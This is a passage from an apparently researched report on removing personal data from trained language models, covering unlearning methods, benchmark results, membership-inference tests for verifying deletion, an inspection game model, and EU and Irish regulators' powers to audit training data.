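Here h is the activations at a chosen layer, h₀ is the original model's activations at that layer, and u is a fixed random direction. The numbers c and α set the strength of each part. The first part pushes activations on the text to be forgotten towards a meaningless point, so that later layers receive little usable information. The second part keeps activations on other text at their original values, but it protects only the kinds of text that the developer includes in its retained sample.

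Researchers introduced RMU to remove dangerous knowledge, such as biology that could help someone make a weapon. According to Xu and colleagues, it lowered one model's scores on questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity while largely preserving its general knowledge. One person's address is a much smaller target for removal, and it appears alongside information about the same town and employer that the model should keep.

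### Output filters

Output filters leave the weights unchanged. The crudest ones, like the filter that made ChatGPT break off at certain names, block an answer completely. But a model retrained without the résumé could still name the engineer's former employer if the bridge company's staff page is in the retain set, so a refusal would withhold more than removing the résumé requires.

*What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (Cong, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimum for the error caused by a filter that blocks too much. If a retrained model would give one of a set of answers with probability ρ, and a method forces that probability down to α, the result differs from the retrained model by at least ρ − α. For example, if the retrained model would name a person's employer 30% of the time and the filter allows 1%, the error is at least 29 percentage points. A filter that blocks too little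 leaves the model able to reveal the same fact in other words.

EASE is meant to subtract only what the forget set (the data to be removed) added to the model. It uses two small helper models, one trained on the forget set together with similar retained text, and the other on the similar retained text alone. Before the original model picks each token, EASE takes its scores for the possible tokens, subtracts a multiple of the first helper's scores and adds back a multiple of the second's.

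Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, built a filter on top of other unlearning methods. The original model drafts an answer, and software checks how much less likely the draft is under a version of the model that has gone through unlearning. If the difference is large, the software rejects the draft and asks for another without the same content words. The unlearned model is used only for this check, so the original model, which still contains the data, keeps running on the developer's servers.

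### The TOFU and MUSE benchmarks

TOFU tests whether a model can lose facts about particular people. Its makers invented 200 authors and wrote 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs, then try to remove what it learned about 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. As *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) explains, they check for damage to its other knowledge by asking about the remaining authors, real authors and general facts. Because the invented authors are fictitious, a model can learn about them only from the fine-tuning, and retraining without the deleted ones for comparison takes little compute.

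MUSE uses longer texts, divided into books and news. The news articles were published by the BBC after August 2023, according to *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026). MUSE tests whether the model can still recite the deleted texts or answer questions about them, and how well it answers questions about texts it should keep.

Cong and colleagues ran many of the methods on both benchmarks. The table shows some of their TOFU results for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Forget quality is high when a statistical test detects no difference between the model's behaviour on the deleted authors and that of a retrained model. Utility measures the tested model's remaining abilities. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

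| Model | Forget quality, 2 authors | Utility, 2 authors | Forget quality, 20 authors | Utility, 20 authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | about 0 | 0.58 | about 0 | 0.56 |
| Retrained without the authors | 1.00 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.40 | 0.48 | about 0 | 0.00 |
| GradDiff | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| NPO | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
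| EASE | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.64 |

Gradient ascent alone ruined the model when used to remove data about 20 authors. Training on the retain set as well prevented the collapse, though GradDiff still reduced the model's utility by about a quarter. EASE scored higher on utility than even the original model, probably because its second helper adds support for answers about the remaining authors.

The news articles in MUSE were harder. Lower scores are better in the first two columns until they reach about the level of the retrained model, and higher scores are better in the third.

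| Model | Recites deleted articles | Answers questions about them | Answers questions about retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.9 | 64.4 | 55.5 |
| Retrained without the articles | 20.2 | 31.7 | 56.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GradDiff | 32.5 | 34.8 | 46.0 |
| NPO | 29.1 | 32.9 | 46.5 |
| RMU | 38.6 | 50.9 | 49.6 |
| SimNPO | 46.1 | 60.4 | 50.1 |
| EASE | 13.1 | 32.3 | 49.9 |

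Every method lowered the model's score on retained articles by about a tenth or more, while retraining did not lower it. SimNPO, which did well on TOFU, left in place most of the knowledge it was meant to delete. MUSE is difficult partly because its forget and retain sets are equally large and overlap in people and events. The same problem affected Tiwary and colleagues' filter. On TOFU with 20 authors, it raised the average retention score of eleven methods from 0.63 to 0.96, but on MUSE's news articles it lowered the score from 0.57 to 0.38 because it often rejected correct answers about articles in the retain set.

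### How far to trust the rankings

The ranking of the methods depends on the model and the scoring rule. With 20 authors to remove, SimNPO scored well above NPO on Cong and colleagues' overall measure for Llama 2 (0.58 against 0.30) but well below it for the newer Llama 3.1 (0.29 against 0.63). In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) gave eight methods the same amount of tuning on TOFU, and SimNPO came first with RMU close behind. GradDiff came last because it suppressed the deleted authors so heavily that the model no longer behaved like one retrained without them, which lowered its privacy score. Xu and colleagues point out that the ranking reverses in GradDiff's favour without the privacy measure.

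Some newer methods have much better reported results. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026), a method called UNLEARN is the only one to pass TOFU's forgetting test on three models while keeping utility close to the original model's. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports the same result for all three sizes of forget set. The first comparison draws on work by the method's inventors, as most favourable results in this field do, and inventors may tune their own method more carefully than its rivals.

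*Deletion You Can Check* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) used a stricter test. Gulati and Wunder fine-tuned small models on 1,000 texts, tried to remove 200 of them, and required a method to remove the data, change little else and keep the model's abilities in the same run. On the scientific abstracts where their test was valid, no setting of GradDiff, NPO or a third method, SCRUB, passed. Weak settings of GradDiff changed too little and strong ones damaged the model. Four settings looked successful on a standard test of removal but increased the model's perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) on retained text at least twelvefold. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

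TOFU and MUSE also test the removal of text that the model was recently fine-tuned on. The engineer's résumé was one page among trillions of tokens of pre-training data, and retraining a large model without it just for comparison is too expensive. Good scores on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that a method would work on the résumé.

### Many small requests

Deletion by an approximate method may not last. Dorna and colleagues describe models that appeared to have lost the data until someone rounded the weights to save memory, and others that regained it unusually fast after a little more training. Developers update their chatbots regularly, and any update could bring the data back.

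Removing data from a trained model is harder when deletion requests arrive every week. After each deletion, the developer has to check it and all the earlier ones, which means 5,050 checks for 100 requests handled one at a time. Each deletion also alters weights that earlier deletions have changed, so small losses in the model's abilities can add up. To protect those abilities, the developer trains the model again on text it is meant to keep (the retain set), which may strengthen its memory of someone who later asks for deletion.

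The O³ method trains a separate small add-on to the model for each removal request and uses a detector to decide when the add-ons apply. According to Xu and colleagues, it preserved the model's abilities better than competing methods across seven datasets, but it needs extra storage and computing, and it depends on the detector recognising the relevant questions. Prompt-based filters have a similar weakness, and Dorna and colleagues consider them impractical once many requests have accumulated. A filter also has to store the names or addresses it blocks, so the developer keeps a list of the people who asked to be removed.

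SISA requires less retraining when deletion requests are handled in batches. With 20 shards, handling 20 requests one by one takes as much computation as a full retraining, while handling them in one batch means retraining on about 64% of the data. But a developer with a one-month deadline can't wait long to build up a batch, and SISA's advantage over full retraining disappears once a batch exceeds about three requests per shard, or 60 requests with 20 shards. A developer with a huge corpus can use more shards, as long as each is large enough to train a good model. Bourtoule and colleagues also suggest putting the data of people who are likely to ask for deletion into small, separate shards, though they warn that this could make the model less fair to those groups.

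### Which methods could meet the legal duties

The table assumes that the weights contain personal data, since otherwise the duty to erase doesn't reach them.

| Duty | Exact retraining or SISA | Approximate methods | Output filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: erase after a successful request | Yes, if the developer finds every copy | Possibly, with good evidence that nobody could reasonably extract the data | No, but they reduce the harm in the meantime |
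| EU: comply with an order to remove unlawful training data | Yes | Doubtful for a large part of the corpus | No |
| India: erase after a user withdraws consent | Yes | Unsettled | Probably not |
| China: delete, or only store the data until deletion is possible | Yes | Unsettled | Only if blocking answers counts as no longer using the data |
| China: stop illegal output and correct the model | Yes, but slowly | Probably, since they are a form of further training | They stop the output but don't correct the model |

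SISA works only for data that the developer sharded before training, so it can't remove data from an existing model that was trained without sharding.

The EU entries for approximate methods are uncertain partly because, as Gulati and Wunder note, Article 17 doesn't define how to test a trained model. The EDPB judges whether a model is anonymous by how likely it is that someone could extract a person's data from it. This standard can be easier to meet than exact unlearning, which allows the deleted record no influence at all. If an approximate method made the engineer's address impossible to recover, a regulator could accept it even if the résumé had left slight traces elsewhere in the weights. The standard can also be harder to meet, because a model retrained without the résumé would still fail if it had memorised the address from the recruitment site's copy.

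## How a claim of deletion can be tested

Suppose the developer tells the engineer in Lyon that the model no longer contains the old home address. The engineer can enter the prompt that used to produce the address and see that the chatbot no longer gives it. But an output filter would have the same effect, and a different prompt might still produce the address. Finding out more requires looking for traces that the résumé left in the model's predictions. Most such checks build on membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given record was in a model's training data.

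### Scoring a record by its loss

Training lowers a model's loss on the text it trains on, so an unusually low loss on a record suggests that the record was in the training data. Researchers test a deletion by comparing the model's loss on the deleted records with its loss on records it never trained on. If the deletion worked, the two losses should be similar.

The usual measure of the difference is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen deleted record has a lower loss than a randomly chosen unseen one. Suppose three deleted records have losses of 1.9, 2.4 and 3.0, and three unseen ones have 2.2, 2.8 and 3.5. The deleted record has the lower loss in six of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.67. An AUC of 0.5 means the losses don't distinguish the groups, and 1 means they separate them perfectly. Some researchers reverse the comparison, so 0.2 shows as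 much separation as 0.8.

Loss also depends on how predictable a text is, and a model may easily predict a standard legal notice without having seen that copy. The choice of comparison group therefore matters a great deal. The popular benchmark WikiMIA treats Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training data and articles from after 2023 as unseen. According to *CheckMIABench* (2026), a classifier that did not use the language model identified 94.7% of the older articles with a 5% false alarm rate, far more than the best membership test on that benchmark. It could only have been detecting differences between the old and new articles.

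*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison fairer by matching the two groups on text quality, date and vocabulary where possible. The best of 18 methods reached an average AUC of only 0.68. Deliberately mismatching the groups moved scores by as much as 0.42. Stronger methods, which train many extra models for comparison, don't do much better on pre-trained language models. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) reports an AUC below 0.7 in practical settings.

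### How much one page changes a model

These weak results could mean that the tests are poor or that a single page leaves little to find. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, separated the two explanations with an experiment on OLMo 2, an open model whose makers publish the training data and the order in which the model saw it. The researchers reran the last 50 billion tokens of the smallest version's main training. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, matched on source, length and difficulty, and inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random. Everything else was the same as in the original run, so the original model shows what would have happened without the inserted documents.

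A document that the model saw once became slightly more predictable to it. In 85% of the 4,832 pairs of this kind, the inserted document gained more predictability than its partner. But the gains varied so much between documents that the test rarely gave a confident result for any single one. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents, it detected 3.8% of the inserted ones. This result used a perfect comparison model, which no outside tester would have. The table shows how the results depend on the comparison model.

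| What the tester compares the model with | AUC for one document | Matched pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting a group |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.52 to 0.57 | – |
| The published version from before this stage of training | 0.60 | 87 |
| A rerun of the stage on the same data in a different order | 0.75 | 14 |
| The original run, identical except for the inserted documents | 0.77 | 13 |

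A claim to have deleted one page that appeared once in the training data is therefore nearly untestable, but a claim about a group of pages is much easier to test. A regulator with a good comparison model and similar profiles that were never in the corpus could plausibly check whether a developer had removed several hundred staff profiles from one company's website, but the engineer could not do the same for one résumé.

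Repeated copies make a document easier to detect, which helps the engineer's case. When Banaei and colleagues inserted scientific papers eight times, the detection rate rose to 79% at a 1% false-alarm rate, although this figure rests on only about 100 pairs. A résumé that recruitment sites have copied may be detectable in the same way. Detection becomes harder as training continues. Documents inserted early in the stage kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end, so a page from early pre-training, with trillions of tokens after it, probably keeps less of its effect.

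### Testing the test

In the same experiment, the model's predictions also changed for documents it had never seen, because it had trained on similar ones. For scientific papers, this side effect (0.042 per token in log-probability) was larger than the effect of including the paper itself (0.023). A deletion test that ignores this side effect could therefore appear to find traces of papers that the developer had removed.

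Gulati and Wunder found a benchmark that goes wrong in this way. Before judging any unlearning method, they tried the membership test on models for which they knew the right answer. They repeated the fine-tuning of their two small models, a Llama and a Qwen, without the 200 texts (out of 1,000) to be deleted. Since the retrained models never saw those texts in fine-tuning, a sound test should give an AUC close to 0.5, and they accepted anything from 0.45 to 0.55.

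| Benchmark | AUC of the retrained Llama | AUC of the retrained Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts (ArxivMIA) | 0.474 | 0.473 |
| Book passages (BookMIA) | 0.122 | 0.257 |
| Book passages, with a better comparison group | Not tested | 0.523 |

On the book passages, a developer that had fully retrained its model would have failed the test. The deleted and unseen passages came from different sets of books, and fine-tuning on the remaining 800 passages probably made the deleted ones more predictable too, because they came from the same set. When Gulati and Wunder drew the comparison passages from the same set as the deleted ones, the AUC for Qwen moved to 0.523. They made this change after seeing the failure and tried it on only one model, so the 0.122 for Llama still has no tested explanation. Checking the models before fine-tuning would not have revealed the problem, since the AUC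 was then 0.46, close to chance.

Once the test itself has passed, an unlearned model has to meet three criteria:

1. The AUC is between 0.45 and 0.55.
2. The loss on the deleted texts rises by at least half as much as it does with retraining, and the loss on the retained texts moves by no more than a fifth of that amount.
3. Perplexity rises by at most 10%, both on retained texts and on texts that the model never saw.

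Suppose retraining raises the average loss on the deleted texts from 2.0 to 2.8. An unlearning method then has to raise it to at least 2.4, and the loss on retained texts may change by at most 0.16. The perplexity limit is tighter in this example. A rise of 0.16 in the loss multiplies perplexity by e^0.16, or about 1.17, which is over the limit, so the loss on retained texts can rise by only about 0.095.

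Each criterion catches a failure that the others miss. On the repaired book test, a strong setting of GradDiff had an AUC of 0.501, almost exactly chance, but the model had collapsed in two of three runs. A broken model performs equally badly on all text, so it passes a membership test. The second criterion guards against mistaking ordinary maintenance for deletion. On the scientific abstracts, updating a model with 200 new texts and deleting nothing still raised the loss on the texts marked for deletion by 13% of the retraining shift.

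The researchers ran every setting three times and required all three runs to pass. If they had averaged the runs instead, one GradDiff setting would have met the second and third criteria, even though only one of its runs met both and none passed the AUC test. On the scientific abstracts with Llama, retraining passed every test in all three runs, while no setting of the approximate methods did.

The thresholds are engineering judgements, as Gulati and Wunder acknowledge, and the perplexity limit looks generous for a model that handles many deletion requests. A developer that let perplexity rise by the full 10% in each of ten deletions would multiply it by 2.6. But the procedure is the most convincing of those discussed here because it includes a case in which deletion certainly happened. Its main limitation is that someone must be able to repeat the training, which in practice restricts it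 to fine-tuning data.

### When deleted records are rare

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms if it searches for something rare. Let π be the share of deleted records among all those tested, t the share of them that the test catches, and f the share of other records that it flags by mistake. The share of flags that are correct is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

If one deleted record is mixed with 100 others, a test that flags 80% of deleted records and has a 10% false alarm rate will, on average, correctly flag 0.8 records and wrongly flag 10. About 7% of its flags (0.8 out of 10.8) would then be correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.8%.

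An auditor who has the model from before and after a deletion can compare the loss on each training record in the two versions to see which records the developer deleted. This method and a more elaborate one had AUCs above 0.99, but Gulati and Wunder projected that, with one deleted record per 100 others, between 37% and 79% of the flagged records would actually have been deleted.

This matters most to a regulator that screens a large corpus for records a developer should have removed. The engineer already has good reason to think the résumé was in the corpus, because Common Crawl copied it, and needs to know only whether a trace remains. For the same test, Banaei and colleagues put the share of correct flags at 79% when half of the tested documents were in the training data and 0.8% when one in 500 was.

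### Looking inside the model

A developer can change what a model says about a person without removing what it has learned. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) looked for leftover information in the model's activations. They trained simple classifiers to tell from the activations whether a text belonged to the deleted set, and used them to estimate how much of this information the original and unlearned models still shared. They measured it in bits, where one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers.

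The table shows their results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, on the invented authors of the TOFU benchmark.

| Method | Forget quality | Information still shared (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| GradDiff | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Retraining | 1.00 | 0.002 |

SimNPO and RMU look equally good when judged by their outputs, but SimNPO left nearly twice as much information in the model as RMU did. RMU's low figure is weaker evidence of deletion, though, because RMU scrambles the activations that the classifiers read. The near-zero result for retraining shows that the measure can recognise a real deletion.

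Goel and colleagues also tried to recover the deleted data, for example by fine-tuning the models on a few harmless texts. Across three model families, the measure of leftover information correlated more closely with the success of these attacks than a standard membership test did.

Their estimate is a lower bound, so a high figure is good evidence that the deletion is incomplete, but a low one may only mean that the classifiers were too simple to find what remained. The researchers compare their method to reading a program's source code instead of just trying to break in, and argue that a regulator who needs proof of removal must have access to the model's internals.

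### Evidence that the developer produces

This kind of audit serves regulators, but the person who asked for deletion may also want proof. Tiwary and colleagues propose that developers should be able to provide it. They judge unlearning methods on four criteria: whether the model forgets the deleted data, whether it keeps the rest, whether outsiders can tell from its answers whose data was deleted, and whether the developer can show evidence of the deletion. They call the last criterion auditability.

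To measure auditability, the developer runs an answer about a person through both the original model and the unlearned one. For each token in the answer, the developer subtracts the unlearned model's log-probability from the original model's, then averages the differences. A large average means that the answer has become much less likely. If the averages are clearly larger for deleted records than for retained ones, the developer has evidence of deletion. An AUC can measure how well the averages separate the two groups.

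None of the eleven methods met all four criteria on the TOFU benchmark when removing data about 20 authors. Eight gave the developer usable evidence, but ten damaged knowledge the model should have kept. Only DPO avoided this damage. It trains the model to prefer answers like "I don't know", and these refusals let outsiders guess whose data the developer had removed.

When a deletion method leaves too little evidence, Tiwary and colleagues first train the model further. This training raises the average gap on deleted answers to 6, which makes each token about 400 (e^6) times less likely, and keeps the gap on retained answers close to zero. For gradient ascent on an 8-billion-parameter model, it raised the audit score from 0.62 to a perfect 1.00. They then hide the change from users with the filter from the previous section, in which the original model drafts the answers.

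A perfect audit score is poor evidence of deletion, because the developer trains the unlearned model until it scores well on the audit. The score shows that the training succeeded, but not that the model resembles one that never saw the data. A model that had never seen an answer would rarely assign its words probabilities 400 times lower on average, since grammar and the question make many of them easy to guess. Gulati and Wunder's AUC test would fail a model with probabilities that low, because it rejects records that look too unfamiliar as well as those that look too familiar.

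If Goel and colleagues ran their classifiers on the model that drafts the answers, they would probably find the deleted authors there. A regulator applying the EDPB's test would have to ask whether anyone could extract the address from that model, and the audit score doesn't help answer that. Tiwary and colleagues themselves warn that someone who obtained either set of weights might use the gap to extract the deleted data, so developers shouldn't apply the method to models with published weights.

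The filter can also replace a correct answer with a false one. When asked whether the invented geologist Hina Ameen held a teaching post, the original model named the University of Karachi, while the filtered system's answer was that she was not tied to any educational institution. A retrained model might also have given a wrong answer. But a confident false statement about a real person creates a new problem under the GDPR, which requires personal data to be accurate.

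The scores can show only that the developer found the right records and that its filter recognises them, but this is useful to a regulator checking how a company handles requests. They prove nothing to the engineer, because only the developer can compute them. Retraining has the same weakness because, as Tiwary and colleagues note, an outsider can't see that it happened.

### A model of inspections

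If proof has to come from inspections, a regulator must decide how many to carry out. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game in which a developer and a regulator each choose without knowing the other's choice.

The developer chooses how thoroughly to delete, expressed as a number ε. With ε = 0, the unlearned model is statistically indistinguishable from a retrained one (apart from a tiny allowance for failure), and with ε = ∞ the developer ignores the request. In between, no outcome can be more than e^ε times as likely under unlearning as under retraining, or the other way round. The regulator chooses the number of inspections m, at a cost of c each. One inspection misses incomplete deletion with a probability of at best e^−ε, so the chance that at least one of m inspections catches it is

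D = 1 − e^(−mε)

A developer that the regulator catches pays a fine p and has to delete again to a required standard ε₀. If η is the share of the training data that people want deleted, and G a constant that depends on the model, the quality of the model after unlearning is u(ε) = −Gη²/ε. Thorough deletion and large requests both reduce it. The two payoffs are

developer: u(ε) − D × (p + u(ε) − u(ε₀))

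regulator: γ₁(pD − mc) − γ₂ε

The developer weighs the quality of its model against the risk of a fine. The regulator gains from fines, loses from the cost of inspections and from poor deletion, and weights the two concerns by γ₁ and γ₂. If the regulator expects a given ε, its best number of inspections is ln(pε/c)/ε. If ε is at most c/p, the best number is zero, because fines would not cover the cost of inspecting.

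Lin and colleagues prove that there is exactly one equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither the regulator nor the developer would want to change alone. Their main result is that when the fine is high and people ask for a lot of data to be deleted, further requests lead the regulator to inspect less. This is because more requests make thorough deletion more burdensome, so the developer becomes careless, and carelessness is easier to detect.

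The effect turns out to be small with the values from their own simulation (a fine of 20, an inspection cost of 1, ε₀ = 0.1 and G = 2,000). Solving their equations gives these equilibria:

| Share of training data to delete | Developer's ε | Inspections | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.08 | 6.2 | 40% |
| 4.6% | 0.14 | 7.4 | 63% |
| 25% | 0.18 | 7.1 | 72% |

Inspections fall by only about 3% between the second and third rows. Below 4.6%, the regulator should inspect more as requests increase. The turning point depends on G, which Lin and colleagues set using a small program that recognises handwritten digits, so nobody knows where it would be for a chatbot.

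The model also assumes that the regulator has a much better test than any that exists for language models, with every inspection performing at its theoretical best and errors independent between inspections. But Lin and colleagues concede that repeated tests of one language model on one résumé would tend to make the same mistake. The rule that a single failed inspection proves a violation is also harsh. If each inspection had a 5% chance of a false alarm, a developer that had deleted all the data would have a 30% chance of being fined after seven independent inspections.

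Lin and colleagues also find that regulators do better by their own measure if they announce in advance how often they will inspect, because they can then commit to fewer inspections. But that measure includes income from fines, and a regulator that gives enough weight to that income ends up with worse deletion than if it had made no announcement.

According to the paper, its main result is reflected in China, which required less frequent audits in 2025, while parts of Europe show the opposite pattern. The comparison is loose because those audits cover the handling of personal data in general, not unlearning.

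### What each test needs

The access that a tester has largely decides which claims it can check.

| Access | What a tester can do | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's answers | Try prompts that used to reveal the data | That the model still reveals the data, but not that the data is gone |
| The probability of each token | Run a membership test | Little about a page that the model saw once; more about pages it saw many times |
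| The model before and after deletion | Compare the loss on each record in the two versions | Which records the developer's changes affected |
| The weights of both versions | Look for the deleted data in the activations | That information remains, but not that none does |
| The training records and code, with enough computing power | Retrain without the data and compare | Whether the unlearned model behaves like one that never saw the data |

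The engineer has only the chatbot's answers. Comparing two versions of a model requires far more access than that, but very little computing. Gulati and Wunder's loss comparison took 0.067 seconds per record on one graphics chip, so checking a million records would take less than a day for models as small as theirs.

Every test that goes beyond the chatbot's answers also depends on the developer supplying the right material. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of methods for verifying unlearning, considers a dishonest developer that controls the whole training process. Such a developer could alter the logs, change the training data, fine-tune the final model until it passes, or hand the inspector a clean model and keep running the old one. An inspector can partly check for a swapped model by giving the same prompts to the public chatbot and the supplied model, but output filters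 and random variation in the answers make the comparison imprecise. If the developer has kept genuine training records, the inspector can use them to repeat a training stage independently.

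## What European regulators can inspect

A developer can refuse to show its training records to an outside engineer, but it can't lawfully refuse a regulator with the right powers. In the EU, those powers come from two laws. The GDPR lets data protection authorities examine the training data itself, as long as some of it is personal. The AI Act applies whether or not the data is personal, but for the large models behind chatbots it mostly lets regulators obtain descriptions of the data and access to the model.

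### Orders under the GDPR

Article 58 of the GDPR gives every data protection authority the same powers. An authority can order a company to provide "any information it requires for the performance of its tasks" (quoted in the online textbook chapter *Transparency towards Stakeholders*). It can also carry out audits, obtain the personal data themselves, and enter the company's premises to examine its equipment. National law sets the procedure for entry, and some countries require a judge's permission. An authority can investigate without a complaint. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

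If the engineer complained, the authority could order the developer to search its corpus for the résumé and hand over every copy. It could also send its own specialists to run the search, so the developer couldn't control what the search found. Article 58 is broad enough to cover the weights and training code that the stronger deletion tests need, although it doesn't say whether a company has to pay for the computing power to retrain a model.

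If the authority finds a breach, it can ban the company from using the data, as well as fining it or ordering erasure.

### Documents, models and datasets under the AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, and for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, lending or medical diagnosis.

The developer of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training content and keep technical documentation explaining how it obtained, selected and filtered the data. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but developers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can request the documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk,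 it can evaluate the model and request access to the source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for misleading answers.

The AI Act's evaluation power mentions the model and its source code but not the training corpus. The European Commission could request samples of the corpus as "additional information", but a developer might object that they aren't necessary because the Act's duties on general-purpose models concern documentation, copyright and safety. A data protection authority could justify the same request much more easily.

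For high-risk systems, the AI Act gives national authorities full access to the training, validation and testing datasets. An authority checking a recruitment tool could read the CVs its maker used to train it. If the maker had built the tool on somebody else's language model, the authority would probably not get the pre-training corpus, because the maker wouldn't have it. The authority could then ask the AI Office for information about the underlying model.

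The 2026 amendments to the AI Act postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 for systems such as recruitment software and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until those duties apply, regulators' right to see the systems' datasets has little practical effect. The amendments also clarified when the AI Office supervises an AI system whose maker also developed the underlying model. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) lists law enforcement, border management, courts and financial institutions among the areas that stay with national authorities.

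| Power | Who gets access | To what | When | Raw data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 58 | The competent data protection authority | Any information it needs, personal data, premises and equipment | After a complaint or on its own initiative | Yes |
| AI Act, training summary | Anyone | A public description of the training content | When the developer releases the model in the EU | No |
| AI Act, request for documents | The European Commission | Technical documentation and further information | On request | Normally no |
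| AI Act, evaluation | The European Commission and experts it appoints | The model, and if necessary its source code | When documents are insufficient, or to investigate serious risks | No |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | National authorities, or the AI Office for some systems | Training, validation and testing datasets | When the postponed duties apply | Yes |

Ireland, where many large technology companies have their European headquarters, has not finished setting up its national supervision of AI. According to the Irish Times (2026), 15 national authorities share the work. The Data Protection Commission's *What is the DPC's role to regulate Artificial Intelligence?* states that the legislation providing for supervision and enforcement powers is forthcoming.

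### What a published summary reveals

The European Commission published a template for the training summaries in July 2025. A developer states the size of its text data in one of three bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. A corpus at the top of the middle band could be 10,000 times the size of one at the bottom. The developer also names the large public datasets it used, describes the data it scraped itself, and says whether it used licensed data, data from its own users or synthetic text.

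For scraped data, the developer must list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content it took from each. Small companies may list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The engineer's personal website, with one résumé on it, would almost certainly be too small to appear. The fuller list of sources in the EDPB's draft Guidelines would be more useful in this case.

The engineer can learn more if the developer used a public dataset. If the summary names Common Crawl, the engineer can look up the website in its public index and see when Common Crawl copied the page. A match shows the résumé was in the source material, but the developer may have filtered it out before training.

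Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, published a summary for its small language model SmolLM3, as did the Swiss institutions behind the Apertus model. Both models were trained mainly on datasets that anyone can download, so a researcher can use the summary to find the text and search it for phone numbers. For a closed model, the same form provides a few dataset names and a list of domains, but outsiders cannot see the licensed records and user chats. Outsiders therefore learn the most from the summaries of developers that were already the most open.

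The template also doesn't require developers to report how much personal data the corpus contains or what share of it the filters removed. A copyright holder can learn from a summary that their newspaper is among the largest domains, but someone whose medical history is in a licensed dataset can learn only that the developer licensed some data.

### Ireland's supervision before launch

Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises the European operations of Google, Meta, OpenAI and many other developers, so its practice is the best evidence of how authorities use their powers. The commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, published in September 2026, describes its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025. This supervision is voluntary and separate from formal inquiries. Companies bring their plans to the regulator, which tries to influence the design before they begin using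 personal data. The report compares this process to a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out products under a regulator's supervision.

Over the five years the regulator dealt with about 180 AI products and services, including language models, facial recognition and systems that check users' ages. The number rose sharply, partly because of generative AI. In May 2026 the deputy commissioner Cathal Ryan said that AI accounted for a quarter of the regulator's engagement with companies and that 79% of this AI work concerned generative products (Linkomies, *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*). The regulator started 200 of its 352 supervision engagements with large technology companies in 2025, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

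Transparency was the most common problem, accounting for 72% of the supervision team's decisions, according to Woollacott (2026) in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*. Some companies had reasons for saying little. A bank, for example, may not want fraudsters to know how its detection system works. The DPC answered that explaining the use of data afterwards never makes up for failing to explain it beforehand. Its other main concern was how companies used legitimate interest as the legal basis for AI training.

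Most of the engagements ended in recommendations, and some of these changed what went into a corpus, which a fine several years later could not have done. LinkedIn told the regulator in March 2025 that it would train its own models on European members' data from November. After the regulator objected, LinkedIn reduced the types of data it would use and the period they covered, improved its measures for excluding members under 18, and added filters for sensitive content on certain pages and groups, including trade union content.

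The Data Protection Commission relied almost entirely on what companies told it. In its summary of the September report, the commission (2026) says it assessed thousands of pages of briefings, risk assessments and compliance documents. For ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks such as booking a restaurant table, the commission also asked for a technical demonstration of the system behind it, and OpenAI showed it the safeguards. None of the commission's published accounts describes staff opening a training dataset.

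The Data Protection Commission says in its annual report that it has not approved LinkedIn's or Meta's training or found it compliant. Each company has to write its own report on how well its safeguards work, LinkedIn within five months of starting and Meta after completing a training run with European data. The commission will also have to police the December 2026 commitments on private messages, and it would need to look at the training data to be sure that companies were keeping those commitments.

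Throughout most of the inquiry that led to its €530 million fine, TikTok told the regulator that it did not store European users' data in China and that staff there only viewed it remotely. In April 2025 it admitted that some of the data had been on Chinese servers, which it had known since February. The regulator's decision covered only remote access, so it had to open a second inquiry in July, and it inspected TikTok's offices in November.

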